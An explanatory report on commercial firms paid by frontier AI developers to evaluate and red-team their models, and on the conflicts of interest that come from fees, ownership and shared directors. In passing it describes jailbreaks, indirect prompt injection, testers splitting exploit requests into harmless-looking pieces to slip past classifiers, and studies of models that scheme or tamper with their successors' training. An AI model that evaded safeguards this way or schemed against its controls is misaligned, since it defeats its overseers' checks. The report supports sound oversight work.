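# Commercial evaluation and red-teaming firms paid by frontier AI developers

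## What developers buy when they pay for outside testing

Frontier developers are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets the boundary at models no more than a year behind the state of the art, and includes companies that significantly extend an existing model as well as those that train one from scratch. Before releasing a model, a frontier developer tests what the model can do and how easily someone could use it to cause harm. Its own staff usually run most of these tests. Outside organisations run others, including commercial firms, such as Gray Swan and Irregular, that charge the developer for the work. Under this developer-pays arrangement, the company whose model is being tested also chooses the tester.

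An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do, scored by a stated method. For example, a tester might give the model 226 hacking challenges and count how many it solves. In red-teaming, which is less structured, testers deliberately try to make a model or its safeguards fail and record what works. Safeguards are the training, filters and monitoring meant to stop a model from causing harm. Many of the filters are classifiers, separate programs that screen requests and answers and block the dangerous ones. A jailbreak is an input that gets past the safeguards. Developers report the tests and their results in a document called a system card, which they publish with each major model. These cards have grown long, and a recent one from Anthropic has more than 200 pages.

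Developers save snapshots of a model, called checkpoints, during training. Outside testers may receive an early snapshot, a late one, or a "helpful-only" version that answers any request, however harmful. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a typical division of labour. Anthropic ran most of the evaluations itself, let external evaluators test versions with and without harmlessness training, and considered their input in its launch decision. In material supplied for the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OpenAI said that more than 100 external red-teamers worked on successive snapshots of GPT-4o for several months before its release.

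Others have had much less time. Apollo Research, a testing organisation, says in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that until recently outsiders often saw only the final checkpoint, shortly before release. By then a company may have been using the model internally for a long while, and Apollo thinks some of the worst risks arise in that period. A misaligned model could, for instance, tamper with the training of its successor. Apollo proposes embedded assessment, in which outside staff work inside the developer with access to non-public systems. Apollo has an interest here, since it is preparing to offer that service, but its point about timing still holds. Developers have begun to adopt the practice. Anthropic started giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit evaluator, in October 2026, and OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors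 in November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the OpenAI agreements but judged that they fell short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive had promised.

### The kinds of test on sale

A capability evaluation measures what a model could do for someone who wanted to cause harm. When a model refuses a task, the tester cannot tell whether it could have done it, so the tester often needs a model with its safeguards lowered. In an August post on outside cyber testing, OpenAI (2026) stressed that such configurations do not show how its models ordinarily behave in public use.

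Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* is a good example of what developers buy. Working with OpenAI, the firm tested the model on 226 challenges against current, off-the-shelf software and hardware, with no planted flaws or prepared route to the goal. GPT-6 Astra solved 86, compared with 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. On the hard challenges, the success rate rose from 17% to 39%, though neither model solved anything in the top category. On a separate suite of long, multi-stage attacks, the average success rate rose from 27% to 59%. Irregular concluded that offensive use of the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but noted that the model had not beaten fully hardened targets. A developer can compare such findings with its own risk thresholds. In its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI rates Astra as its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability,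 at which company policy requires safeguards even for internal use.

In safeguard red-teaming, the protections stay on and the tester tries to get past them. The developer receives working attacks or a record of failed attempts. Results are usually summarised as an attack success rate, which is either the share of attempts that produce the forbidden behaviour or the share of test cases in which an attack produces it within a set number of attempts. The rate means little without the number of attempts allowed. Gray Swan's benchmark for indirect prompt injection uses 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks selected from public competitions. In this kind of attack, the attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent will read, such as an email. On this benchmark, Anthropic reports a success rate against Claude Fable 5.1 of 0.1% when the attacker has one attempt and 1.0% with fifteen. Campaigns with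 human testers involve other choices too. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* lists the scope of testing, the selection of testers, the models they may use and the format of their final reports as key parts of the company's own campaigns.

OpenAI distinguishes red-teaming, which stresses particular safeguards, from expert probing, which collects specialists' judgement of how useful the model would be. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes how, for ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, a panel of subject-matter experts took a helpful-only model through biological scenarios they had devised, from beginning to end. They then scored how much its guidance would help an expert like themselves compared with a novice. The developer gets a survey of informed opinion, which OpenAI treated as one input to the decision to deploy.

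A developer can also pay outsiders to review its methods without running any tests. OpenAI did this for gpt-oss, a model whose weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) anyone can download and alter. OpenAI worried that a malicious user might retrain the model into something dangerous in biology or cybersecurity, so it retrained the model that way itself to estimate the worst case. Over several weeks, it shared the outputs and the details of its procedure with outside assessors and collected their recommendations. It then recorded which ones it had adopted and explained why it had rejected the others. OpenAI chose a review because few organisations outside the large laboratories have the infrastructure to repeat the experiment. That is a fair reason, but a review leaves the assessors dependent on experiments that the developer ran.

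Unlike all of these, audits measure a developer against a standard. Brundage and colleagues define a frontier AI audit as rigorous third-party work that uses deep, secure access to non-public information to verify a developer's safety and security claims and to evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards. The audit covers the whole company, including its information security, its internal use of models and how it makes safety decisions. They propose four assurance levels, ranging from audits that rely heavily on what the company provides to audits that can rule out material deception by the company. In January 2026 they placed the best existing practice at the lowest level and considered the top two not yet feasible. Full audits were therefore more a proposal than something developers could buy, and the standards an auditor would apply were still underdeveloped.

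### What the tests are for

The same kinds of work can also be sorted by purpose. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that represents frontier developers, names three purposes in its report *Third-Party Assessments* (2025): confirmation, robustness and supplementation.

Confirmation, as in the gpt-oss review, means checking an assessment the developer has already made. An assessor may rerun the developer's tests, but rerunning all of them is expensive, so assessors more commonly pick results that are surprising or close to a danger threshold. The assessor may instead check whether a test measures what it is meant to measure, for example whether a quiz about pathogens detects the ability to build a weapon or only knowledge of microbiology. A broader review examines the whole argument, from the evidence to the decision to release. Each method can miss problems. Reading a test's design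 will not reveal an error in how someone ran it, and documents describe how a system's makers intended it to work, which may differ from how it behaves under attack.

To make findings more robust, assessors use their own methods, which may include open-ended evaluations or direct attacks on the safeguards. A conclusion deserves more confidence when several teams reach it by different methods. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that the quality of outside methods varies and that even expert teams can miss a novel attack.

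Supplementation is closer to hiring contractors. The developer lacks a specialist, or enough staff during a busy period of testing, so outsiders design and run tests for its internal use. The Forum's report says this work is less about evaluating safety claims. When a system card names an outside firm, that firm may therefore have done anything from challenging the developer's conclusions to supplying extra labour to reach them.

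The report leaves out regulatory compliance and broader auditing, and it takes the buyer's point of view. It recommends that developers give assessors only the minimum information necessary. Brundage and colleagues want assessors to have much more, because public information rarely shows whether a company has softened or withheld negative findings. How much information assessors need depends largely on their purpose. A chemist hired to test a model's chemistry needs little beyond the model, but someone vouching for the company's safety claims needs access to material the company would prefer not to show.

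The plainest reasons developers pay for outside testing are scarce expertise and extra staff. Few people can both draw out a model's full abilities and judge a biological or cyber threat, and a developer that hires them for a few weeks need not keep a standing team for every risk. Developers also want credibility. Brundage and colleagues expect outside review to win over enterprise customers and government agencies, and perhaps to serve as evidence in court that a company took reasonable care. Anthropic writes in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it cannot publish everything that bears on safety, since some of it would help attackers or competitors, so it lets evaluators see the material and report their conclusions. Another reason is current and expected regulation. Anthropic engages external evaluators as part of the framework it uses to comply with Californian and European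 rules, and Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, list several new state laws, including one in Illinois that will require annual outside audits from 2028.

### "Third-party" and "independent"

A third-party evaluator is an outside organisation that tests a developer's models, whether or not the developer pays it. It may still depend on the developer for income, access to the model or permission to publish. Writers in the field often treat being third-party and being independent as the same thing, but the Frontier Model Forum accepts that a company's own staff may carry out an open-ended assessment if they are sufficiently independent of the teams they are checking.

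*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) sets a stricter standard for independence. Evaluators must use their own judgement about methods and interpretation, and communicate their findings without undue influence from the developer or whoever supplies the infrastructure. They also need the practical ability to run and repeat tests, and the means to keep going over time. The paper opens with a non-commercial example, a 2025 joint exercise of national AI safety institutes. Kenyan researchers wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili, but Singapore and the United Kingdom led the exercise, and there is no record that Kenya ran any of the models. A paid firm can likewise contribute a lot but have little control if it designs a clever test and then runs it on access that the developer may withdraw.

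Organizations disagree about how much financial separation an evaluator needs to be independent. Anthropic says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially or operationally. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks for full editorial control, no ownership or governance by frontier developers, no other significant business with them, and no payment that depends on the findings. These conditions allow a flat fee. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, never makes payment depend on results, and reports that some decline it. It also reviews and approves their publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, which is hard to reconcile with full editorial control. Kalkar and colleagues say that the company controls the terms whether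 it invites an evaluator or commissions one.

### Private diagnosis and public assurance

How much this matters depends on who will use the result. Private diagnosis gives the developer results it can use to fix faults, while public assurance gives outsiders a reason to trust a model or a company. A developer paying for a diagnosis has good reason to want faults found, because one found before release costs less than one found afterwards. When the result is for customers or regulators, the developer benefits from a favorable one.

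The two uses also require different evidence. A single working attack shows that a safeguard has a hole, and the engineer can reproduce it regardless of who paid the tester. A report that testers found no hole is only as good as their search, so a reader has to know how long they looked, how skilled they were and what the developer let them try.

One test can serve both uses, as Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.1 shows. Anthropic writes that it works with external partners "to proactively find and patch jailbreaks", which is diagnosis. The card also includes results from a contracted tester, Trajectory Labs, whose staff made more than 6,500 requests over roughly 74 hours, trying to get the model to reproduce exploits for publicly documented software flaws. They reported 11 candidate breaks, and Anthropic reviewed the transcripts and judged one to be permitted use. In the other ten, the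 testers had split the task into pieces that each looked harmless. Six of those sessions produced no working exploit, and the other four produced one only with help from a second, less capable model.

Those ten sessions are the valuable part for an engineer because they show a way to hide an attack from the classifiers. A customer who reads the card will more likely remember that the testers found no universal jailbreak and got no complete exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. Anthropic adds that it expects weaker models would do about as well unaided. It may be right, and the card gives more detail than many readers would ask for. But Trajectory Labs supplied the 11 candidate breaks and Anthropic judged their significance, so a reader who wants assurance from the test has to trust Anthropic's interpretation as well as Trajectory Labs' work.

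## The firms, their products and their customers

Trajectory Labs works in a small market. Brundage and colleagues count only a few specialised private evaluators, many of which focus on particular risks, and a few government agencies, such as the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, CAISI. They use "private" to mean non-governmental, and their examples include the nonprofit METR and the venture-backed Irregular. There are also few buyers, as only some developers take part, all of them voluntarily. Most of the evaluations they commission cover a model's capabilities rather than the company that developed it.

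### How much testing outsiders do

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a study from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), covers 75 public system cards. It traces each evaluation cited in the cards to the organisation that conducted it and to that organisation's funders. Of the 519 evaluations, 68% were internal to the developer. Other organisations conducted the remaining 166 or so, a little over two per card.

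Different developers use the same outside evaluators, and some fund the organisations that help evaluate their models. An evaluator with several developers as clients depends less on any one of them. But if its method misses something, several companies' system cards will have the same gap.

The study also tests whether a few sources supply an unusual share of the money. The funding it found is significantly more concentrated than chance allocation would produce, with the same philanthropists, companies and governments appearing repeatedly. But few funders are interested in AI safety, and those that are tend to back groups with a track record. Funding in almost any young, specialised field would probably also be more concentrated than chance would produce. The result supports the study's call for a wider funder base, but it is not evidence that a funder changed a finding.

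The map's main limitation, acknowledged in the study, is that it can show only what evaluators and funders choose to disclose. Foundations often publish their grants, but commercial testers have little reason to publish their invoices, so the map probably understates developers' payments relative to philanthropy. It also misses tests that a developer bought for its own engineers and never mentioned in a system card. The 68% figure is a share of the entries in system cards and may differ a good deal from the share of the work, because a week of attacks by skilled people counts the same as one run of a standard benchmark.

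### Gray Swan

Gray Swan grew out of AI security research at Carnegie Mellon University. Its co-founders Matt Fredrikson, the chief executive, and Zico Kolter, the chief scientist, had spent more than a decade studying how AI systems fail under attack. The company announced a $40 million Series A, usually a start-up's first large round of venture funding, in *Gray Swan, The AI Security Company Trusted by Every Major Frontier Lab* (Link, 2026). The venture firms Wing and Madrona led the round. Other investors included Samsung Next, the trading firm Hudson River Trading and the venture arm of Snowflake, a data-storage company.

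Gray Swan has three products. Arena is an ongoing competition in which, by the firm's count, more than 15,000 researchers and security professionals try to break AI models. Shade is an automated attacker that customers run against their own models before release and in routine checks on each software change. Cygnal monitors a model or agent in use and blocks behaviour that violates rules the customer has written.

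Gray Swan says its Arena competition has generated more than a million high-quality records of attacks, which it uses to train the models behind its other two products, Shade and Cygnal. Contestants who try to break AI models therefore also supply training data for a security product that Gray Swan sells to ordinary businesses. This is useful because a filter trained on last month's attacks should do better than one trained on last year's. But Gray Swan also sells both the test that reveals a weakness and a remedy for it. With a business customer, that gives the firm a reason to find more faults, whereas people usually worry that paid testers will find too few.

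In the headline of its announcement, Gray Swan claims that every major frontier lab trusts it, but the text names only Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The company also says that 11 recent system cards cite it. These citations are good evidence that developers find its work useful, but they do not show how many tests its staff carried out. A developer may cite Gray Swan without having commissioned a new attack on its model. Gray Swan says developers have built its benchmarks into their safety evaluations, and a developer that has a benchmark can run it repeatedly.

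Most of the new money is for selling to other businesses. Gray Swan reports more than 20 customers across frontier developers and large companies, and it says the funding will help scale its enterprise product, though it also plans to deepen its work with developers. Snowflake, an investor, has also built Gray Swan's protection into its own platform, which gives Gray Swan a route to Snowflake's customers. In the announcement, Jake Flomenberg, a partner at Wing, said that few security vendors have frontier developers as customers and that Gray Swan is also "named in their system cards". He added that corporate security teams now hold their own AI to the same standard.

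A mention in a system card benefits Gray Swan beyond any fee for the testing, because it helps sell Cygnal and Shade to companies that have never trained a model. Developers decide what goes into system cards, so a tester in this position might depend very little on developers' fees and still care a great deal about staying on good terms with them.

### Irregular

Irregular, whose tests of GPT-6 Astra appeared above, started in 2023 as Pattern Labs. It focuses on what AI could do in a cyberattack. According to SiliconANGLE's *Irregular raises $80M to set AI security standards for frontier models* (2025), the firm tests models in controlled simulations where they try, for example, to evade antivirus software or infiltrate a system. It measures how well the models attack and how well they withstand attack. The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind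 had hired Irregular to examine how people might use their models for cyberattacks or fraud, and to recommend ways to prevent it.

OpenAI described some of the outside testing of its model o3 in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), part of the nonprofit's questioning of AI companies about their safety practices. Pattern Labs tested evasion, simulated attacks on networks and the exploitation of software vulnerabilities. OpenAI also listed METR, Apollo Research and two government institutes as testers of o3. It said it had paid private consultants "in some instances" but did not name them, so the answer does not establish which of these organisations were paid to test o3.

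Besides tests, Irregular sells or shares defensive tools, frameworks and scoring systems, and advises developers on security plans, compliance and deployment policy, according to SiliconANGLE. One of the frameworks, SOLVE, grades the difficulty of hacking challenges. Anthropic used it to assess the cyber risks of Claude 4, and the British government uses it too. Developers can apply a method like this without giving Irregular access to their models, so it can spread further than the firm's own staff could. Irregular has also written a paper with Anthropic on protecting model weights and users' data through confidential computing, in which the hardware shields data even while a program is working on it, and another with the research organisation RAND on the theft and misuse of models.

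This makes Irregular a consultant as well as a tester. The combination is common in computer security, where the person who broke into a system is often the best person to explain how to fix it. It is useful when a developer wants a private diagnosis but more awkward when the tests are meant to assure the public, because the firm may later have to report on whether defences it advised on work.

The $80 million that Irregular announced in September 2025 came mainly from two venture firms, Sequoia Capital and Redpoint Ventures. Shaun Maguire, a partner at Sequoia, said that "the real AI security threats haven't emerged yet" and praised the team for thinking far ahead. Investors were paying for a market they expected to exist later, so the size of the round is a poor guide to what developers spent on tests in 2025. By late 2026, Maguire's forecast looked reasonable, given Irregular's own findings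 about GPT-6 Astra.

### Scale AI

Scale AI is a much larger company, and testing is a sideline for it. It mainly sells data to developers, who need enormous numbers of examples that people have written, labelled or ranked. Scale recruits and manages the people who produce these examples. Such a workforce can also write test questions, grade a model's answers or try to provoke harmful ones, so evaluation and red-teaming are natural additions to its business.

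Scale's research group, the Safety, Evaluations and Alignment Lab (SEAL), publishes rankings of models on tests whose questions Scale mostly keeps private so that developers can't train their models on them. Scale and the nonprofit Center for AI Safety built Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions that many developers have used to report progress. In 2023, Scale supplied the platform on which more than 2,000 visitors to DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas, attacked models from several developers.

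In its public rankings, Scale chooses the test and publishes the scores, while in paid red-teaming the customer can keep the results private. Scale also sells data that developers use to build models, unlike Gray Swan and Irregular, whose side businesses are in defending models. The data business complicates both of Scale's evaluation services. If Scale has sold a developer examples for improving a model's reasoning and then tests that reasoning, it is partly measuring the value of its own product.

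Customers have shown that they care who owns a supplier. After Meta bought a 49% stake in Scale in June 2025, OpenAI confirmed that it was winding down its work with the company. That work mainly involved data, but a developer that is unwilling to send training plans to a firm half-owned by a competitor would have at least as much reason not to send it an unreleased model.

### Haize Labs and its sale

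Leonard Tang started Haize Labs in 2024. Dina (2026) reports in *Beacon buys Haize Labs to stop its AI agents going wrong* that Haize did red-teaming and worked on safeguards for frontier developers. It also sold large companies a platform for evaluating AI systems and monitoring them in use, and helped small businesses for free. Scott (2026), in *Beacon buys New York’s Haize Labs to boost AI reliability*, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Air Canada, Deloitte and the games company Epic Games among its clients.

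On 17 September 2026, Beacon Software announced that it had bought the company on undisclosed terms. Beacon is a Toronto holding company that buys established software firms in fields such as education, utilities and recreation and equips them with AI. It raised $225 million in June, and by September it owned 45 firms, which together serve more than 22,000 businesses and institutions.

Haize's team became Beacon's applied AI research group. Tang became vice president of AI research, responsible for the AI system that Beacon installs across the companies it owns. Co-founder Steve Li also moved to Beacon. Tang said that the largest corporations would have plenty of AI, and that the harder problem was making it useful to the rest of the economy. Scott reports that Haize's work for small businesses, including family restaurants and immigration law firms, helped attract Beacon.

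All of these jobs are inside Beacon, and Scott mentions no continuing service for outside clients. Neither Beacon's plans nor Tang's remarks suggest that testing frontier models is still a priority. OpenAI and Anthropic have therefore probably lost a supplier, although the new group could still take outside work.

Nothing about the sale suggests that a developer pushed Haize out of the market. But Adan and colleagues list having the resources to keep operating over time as a condition of independence, and Haize's owners found a better use for its staff. When a firm like this leaves, its clients lose people who remember how earlier models failed and which attacks nearly worked. A new supplier can repeat the old one's written tests, but much of a red-teamer's skill is in knowing what to try next.

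### Apollo Research

Apollo Research studies scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues aims that its developers did not intend. It began as a nonprofit project under a fiscal sponsor, an existing charity that handles money and legal duties for a newer group. In January 2026, it announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a legal duty to weigh a stated public purpose alongside its shareholders' interests (Apollo Research, 2026). Apollo Research's *About Apollo* confirms that it is now one.

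Apollo said it made the change because it had seen a "quickly growing market demand" for its research and evaluations and thought a nonprofit would struggle to meet it at scale. To carry over the existing work, the new company bought intellectual property from the nonprofit at a price set by an outside valuer. It raised a seed round led by the venture firm 50Y but did not disclose the amount. Philanthropic funding still covers part of its governance work and some of its research.

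By December 2024, Apollo Research had partnerships with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and was starting new ones with Amazon and Microsoft (Apollo Research, 2024). It says it ran evaluations for "all major labs" in 2025 but does not define the phrase. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists a contribution to the July 2026 system card for GPT-5.6 Sol. For that card, Apollo tested the model for strategic deception, scheming and sabotage, and compared it with earlier models and with pre-release checkpoints.

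A partnership does not necessarily involve a fee. Apollo's comments about market demand suggest that some developers pay for its work, and it expects more to do so, but its announcement does not name a paying developer or state how much Apollo earns from them. It is safer to call Apollo a commercial evaluator with mixed funding than to assume that it was paid for its work on every system card on its list.

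The second product is Apollo's monitoring software, Watcher, which is meant first to let customers see and control what AI coding agents are doing. Apollo plans to start with firms at the frontier of building or using such agents and later adapt its tools for a broader market. Some of those first customers could be the developers whose models Apollo evaluates. The AI Evaluator Forum's conditions for embedded evaluators rule out other significant business with a frontier developer, so a large sale of Watcher to OpenAI, for example, would violate them. Apollo's announcements don't indicate that such a sale has taken place.

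Apollo has tried to guard against pressure from its new owners. It reserved two board seats for "mission directors", who are independent of the company and its funders and may put the mission ahead of other considerations. These are the third seat and, once the board has grown, the sixth. The first mission director is Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher known for his forecasts of AI progress. The board had three seats at the time of the announcement, so the other two directors could outvote him. A dispute over the wording of a single evaluation might also never reach the board.

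The newest part of the business is embedded assessment. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month project in which six Apollo staff work within OpenAI, looking for signs that models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors. They will examine whether training rewards such behaviour, whether tests can bring it out, whether it has happened during internal use, and whether the reasoning behind it would be detectable. A tester given only the finished model could not answer the questions about training and internal use. Apollo intends to publish two reports.

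### Goodfire

OpenAI chose Goodfire for the same programme. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors; the other two, METR and Transluce, are nonprofits. Goodfire is a commercial company that works on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it processes information. While an ordinary evaluator scores a model's responses to tasks, Goodfire examines the internal activity that produced them, which might reveal problems that the responses do not. It has used similar methods on scientific models, including Evo 2, a DNA model it studied with the Arc Institute.

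At OpenAI, Goodfire's researchers will use their company's software to analyse models, mainly to monitor and debug training runs and to help with alignment. OpenAI says, in a description quoted by Mowshowitz, that the findings are primarily for its own researchers, who will use them to make safety improvements. Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thought this looked a lot like contract work, and on OpenAI's description he is right. The work is private diagnosis, although a reader could easily take the title "embedded assessor" to mean public assurance.

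The title covers very different jobs partly because nobody has settled its meaning. OpenAI told NPR that embedded evaluations currently had no standards and that it hoped these first projects would help establish good practice (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). For now, a reader has to look up each assessor's assignment to learn whether it is checking OpenAI's claims or helping OpenAI's engineers.

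It is unclear whether OpenAI pays Goodfire. OpenAI's description of the assignment mentions no fee, and Goodfire may be one of the assessors that decline payment. Mowshowitz relays a press report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire turned the idea down because it believed it could be more valuable on its own. If the report is accurate, OpenAI now presents a company it considered buying as an outside assessor.

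### Prices, contracts and revenue

The table compares the six businesses. It lists a developer as a client if the firm, a developer or a news report has described work for that client, even if no one has confirmed a payment.

| Firm | What it sells | Known developer clients | Other income or support | Latest funding or change of owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan | Attack competitions, automated red-teaming, a defence product | Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta | Sales to large companies | $40 million Series A, May 2026 |
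| Irregular | Cyber evaluations, red-teaming, defensive tools, security advice | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind | Works with governments, on undisclosed terms | $80 million, announced September 2025 |
| Scale AI | Training data, with evaluation and red-teaming beside it | OpenAI (data, until it wound the work down) | Data sales are the main business | Meta bought a 49% stake, June 2025 |
| Haize Labs | Until its sale: red-teaming, safeguards, evaluation and monitoring tools | Anthropic, OpenAI | Sales to large companies | Sold to Beacon, September 2026, terms undisclosed |
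| Apollo Research | Evaluations for scheming, a monitoring tool | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind | Philanthropy | Seed round announced January 2026, amount undisclosed |
| Goodfire | Interpretability research and software | OpenAI | Scientific collaborations, on undisclosed terms | Reported OpenAI interest at over $5 billion |

The table omits prices because neither the firms' announcements nor the reports on them give any. Gray Swan published its number of customers but not its revenue. SiliconANGLE's report on Irregular gives the size of the investment but not of any contract, and Apollo disclosed neither its fees nor the amount it raised.

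The most useful missing number is the share of each firm's revenue that comes from the developers it tests. Gray Swan, for example, has 20-odd customers. If they all paid the same, the three developers it names would account for less than a sixth of its income. But frontier developers have unusual needs and very large budgets, so those three could easily bring in more than all the rest together. Losing Anthropic as a client would hardly affect Gray Swan in the first case, but might force it to dismiss staff in the second.

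A firm with tens of millions of dollars in venture capital can keep paying its staff for a time after losing a client. But investors want growth, and there are too few frontier developers to provide much of it. Gray Swan and Apollo have both said they intend to sell more widely, and Haize's team has started working on software for campgrounds and construction companies.

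## Owners, investors and board members with interests on both sides

Besides paying fees, a frontier developer can gain influence over a firm that tests its models by owning part of it, buying all of it or sharing a director with it. A list of the firm's clients and fees would show none of these ties.

A testing firm that works for a fee can lose its contract by displeasing the developer, but it can also end the tie by declining to renew. A shareholding lasts until the holder sells it. The strength of that tie depends on the size of the stake and whether it carries votes or a board seat, so a small passive stake may matter less to a testing firm than one large contract. The tie is strongest when a developer buys the whole firm, because it can then replace the managers and decide what the firm works on. Sharing a director gives neither company a claim on the other's profits, but the director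 owes duties to both while serving on both boards.

Outsiders can see some ownership and board ties more easily than fees. A company that buys a testing firm usually announces it, and directors' names are public, while most testing contracts are private. Small investments are harder to judge, since a start-up may name its investors without saying how much each put in. Sale talks are the hardest to see, because outsiders usually learn of them only through leaks.

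### Meta's stake in Scale AI

Meta paid $14.3 billion for a 49% stake in Scale AI. According to Axios' *Meta finalizes $15 billion deal for Scale AI stake* (2025), the shares carried no votes, and the price valued the whole company at more than $29 billion. Scale said it would remain independent, with deeper commercial ties to Meta. But Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, moved to Meta to work on "superintelligence" and kept his seat on Scale's board, as Fortune (2025) reported. A senior Meta employee could therefore still help govern a company that supplied Meta's competitors.

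Meta's competitors reacted within days. Google, Scale's largest customer, had planned to spend about $200 million that year on human-labelled training data from Scale. Reuters' *Google, Scale AI's largest customer, plans split after Meta deal* (2025) cited five sources who said Google now planned to leave. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, first signalled that OpenAI would keep working with Scale, but later that week Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI was phasing the work out. The timing suggests that Meta's investment was a reason, though OpenAI may have had others.

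The reported worry was that Meta might learn what its rivals were building, which could concern a customer even if the supplier's work was accurate. The $200 million was for data, not tests. The episode is good evidence of how developers treat a supplier after a competitor buys into it, but it doesn't show that Scale's evaluations became more favorable to Meta.

Readers of Scale's public rankings should know about Meta's stake in the company whenever a Meta model appears in them. Most of the questions are private, so outsiders cannot easily recheck a score and have to trust Scale. Meta's investment was among the most widely reported deals of the year, but someone who sees a Scale score in a system card a year or two later may not remember it. The card would need to mention the investment beside the score.

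### OpenAI and Promptfoo

OpenAI went further with the start-up Promptfoo, announcing on 9 March 2026 that it planned to buy the whole firm for an undisclosed price, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to acquire Promptfoo to expand AI application testing capabilities* (2026). Promptfoo's software lets companies test their own AI applications for weaknesses such as prompt injection, jailbreaks and leaks of private data. Its founders, Webster and D'Angelo, wrote in *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI* that more than 350,000 developers had used the software and that teams at over a quarter of Fortune 500 companies relied on it.

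Promptfoo's position differs from that of Gray Swan or Irregular because its customers mostly test their own products, but the results still matter a great deal to frontier developers. A bank choosing between an OpenAI model and an Anthropic model for its customer-service agent might run the same attacks on both and buy the one that holds up better. After Promptfoo's acquisition, the maker of one of those models would own the test.

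The founders promised that Promptfoo would remain open source and keep serving its users and customers. OpenAI said that once the deal closed it would build the technology into Frontier, its platform for companies that want to run AI "coworkers". Open code does protect users, because anyone can read the tests and, if OpenAI biased them in its own favor, copy an earlier version and develop it separately. But reading the code does not reveal which tests are missing. OpenAI could be slow to add an attack that worked unusually well against its own models, and an outsider would have trouble telling this apart from an ordinary backlog.

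The investment-research firm Sacra thinks the problem is trust, since Promptfoo's software still works with models from Anthropic, Google, Mistral and others. In *Promptfoo Trust Risk Post Acquisition*, Sacra treats neutrality as part of what Promptfoo was selling, and argues that companies using several developers' models now have a reason to prefer another company's tool. Sacra gives no count of customers who left, but its forecast is reasonable, particularly as developers are becoming rivals in this business too. The Next Web notes in *The open-source AI red-teaming tool used by Fortune 500 companies* that OpenAI widened access to its own security agent on the day it announced the deal, and that Anthropic had launched a similar product in February.

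OpenAI and Promptfoo's founders told Promptfoo's users about the sale. But if a software company shows its customers a clean Promptfoo scan of an assistant that runs on an OpenAI model, those customers need to know who owns the scanner, and they depend on the software company to tell them.

### Zico Kolter's two positions

In August 2024 OpenAI appointed Zico Kolter, a co-founder of Gray Swan, to its board. He chairs the Safety and Security Committee, which governs safety and security practices across OpenAI, according to the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI's for-profit company. Gray Swan says it works with OpenAI, so Kolter helps run a firm that sells safety testing while overseeing safety at one of its customers.

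The same research qualified him for both jobs. In 2023 his team found a way to generate jailbreaks automatically, and he and the people behind Gray Swan used it to make ChatGPT produce insults and bomb recipes. The Bradford Era (2024), a Pennsylvania newspaper, quoted him as saying, "You can't rely on companies to do all their own auditing." He is highly qualified to help a board understand attacks on its models.

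Kolter also has weaker ties to OpenAI's commercial interests than most of his fellow directors. The foundation and the for-profit company have separate boards with nearly the same members. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, a website critical of the company, Kolter and Paul Christiano are the only two of the foundation's 11 directors who do not also sit on the for-profit's board. In October 2025, OpenAI promised the attorneys general of California and Delaware that safety and security decisions would come before financial ones (Fortune, 2025).

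That arrangement separates Kolter from OpenAI's investors but doesn't address his connection to Gray Swan. An OpenAI manager choosing a red-teaming firm may know that the chair of the safety committee founded one of the candidates. A Gray Swan employee who finds an embarrassing fault in an OpenAI model may know that a founder of Gray Swan helps govern OpenAI. Both could feel pressure even if Kolter does nothing improper or never hears about the contract. But his experience could also make it harder for OpenAI's staff to pass off a weak test as a strong one.

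Kolter's committee also deals with other testers. Transluce is assessing OpenAI's alignment tests without payment. Under the terms in its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the committee will receive Transluce's complete findings, and Transluce can bring it disputes about access or redactions. OpenAI may screen Transluce's staff for conflicts of interest before they start. A similar check on the people who receive the findings would be just as sensible. Any rules OpenAI has published on when Kolter must step aside from matters involving Gray Swan are not easy to find, though it may have private ones.

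OpenAI disclosed Kolter's connection to Gray Swan when it appointed him, describing him as the firm's chief technical advisor. Datadog's *Zico Kolter*, a conference biography, adds that he co-founded the firm. These facts are public, but they appear in appointment notices and biographies. A reader who sees Gray Swan named in an OpenAI system card would need them in the card itself, along with whether Kolter owns shares in the firm and whether he had any part in choosing it or reviewing its results.

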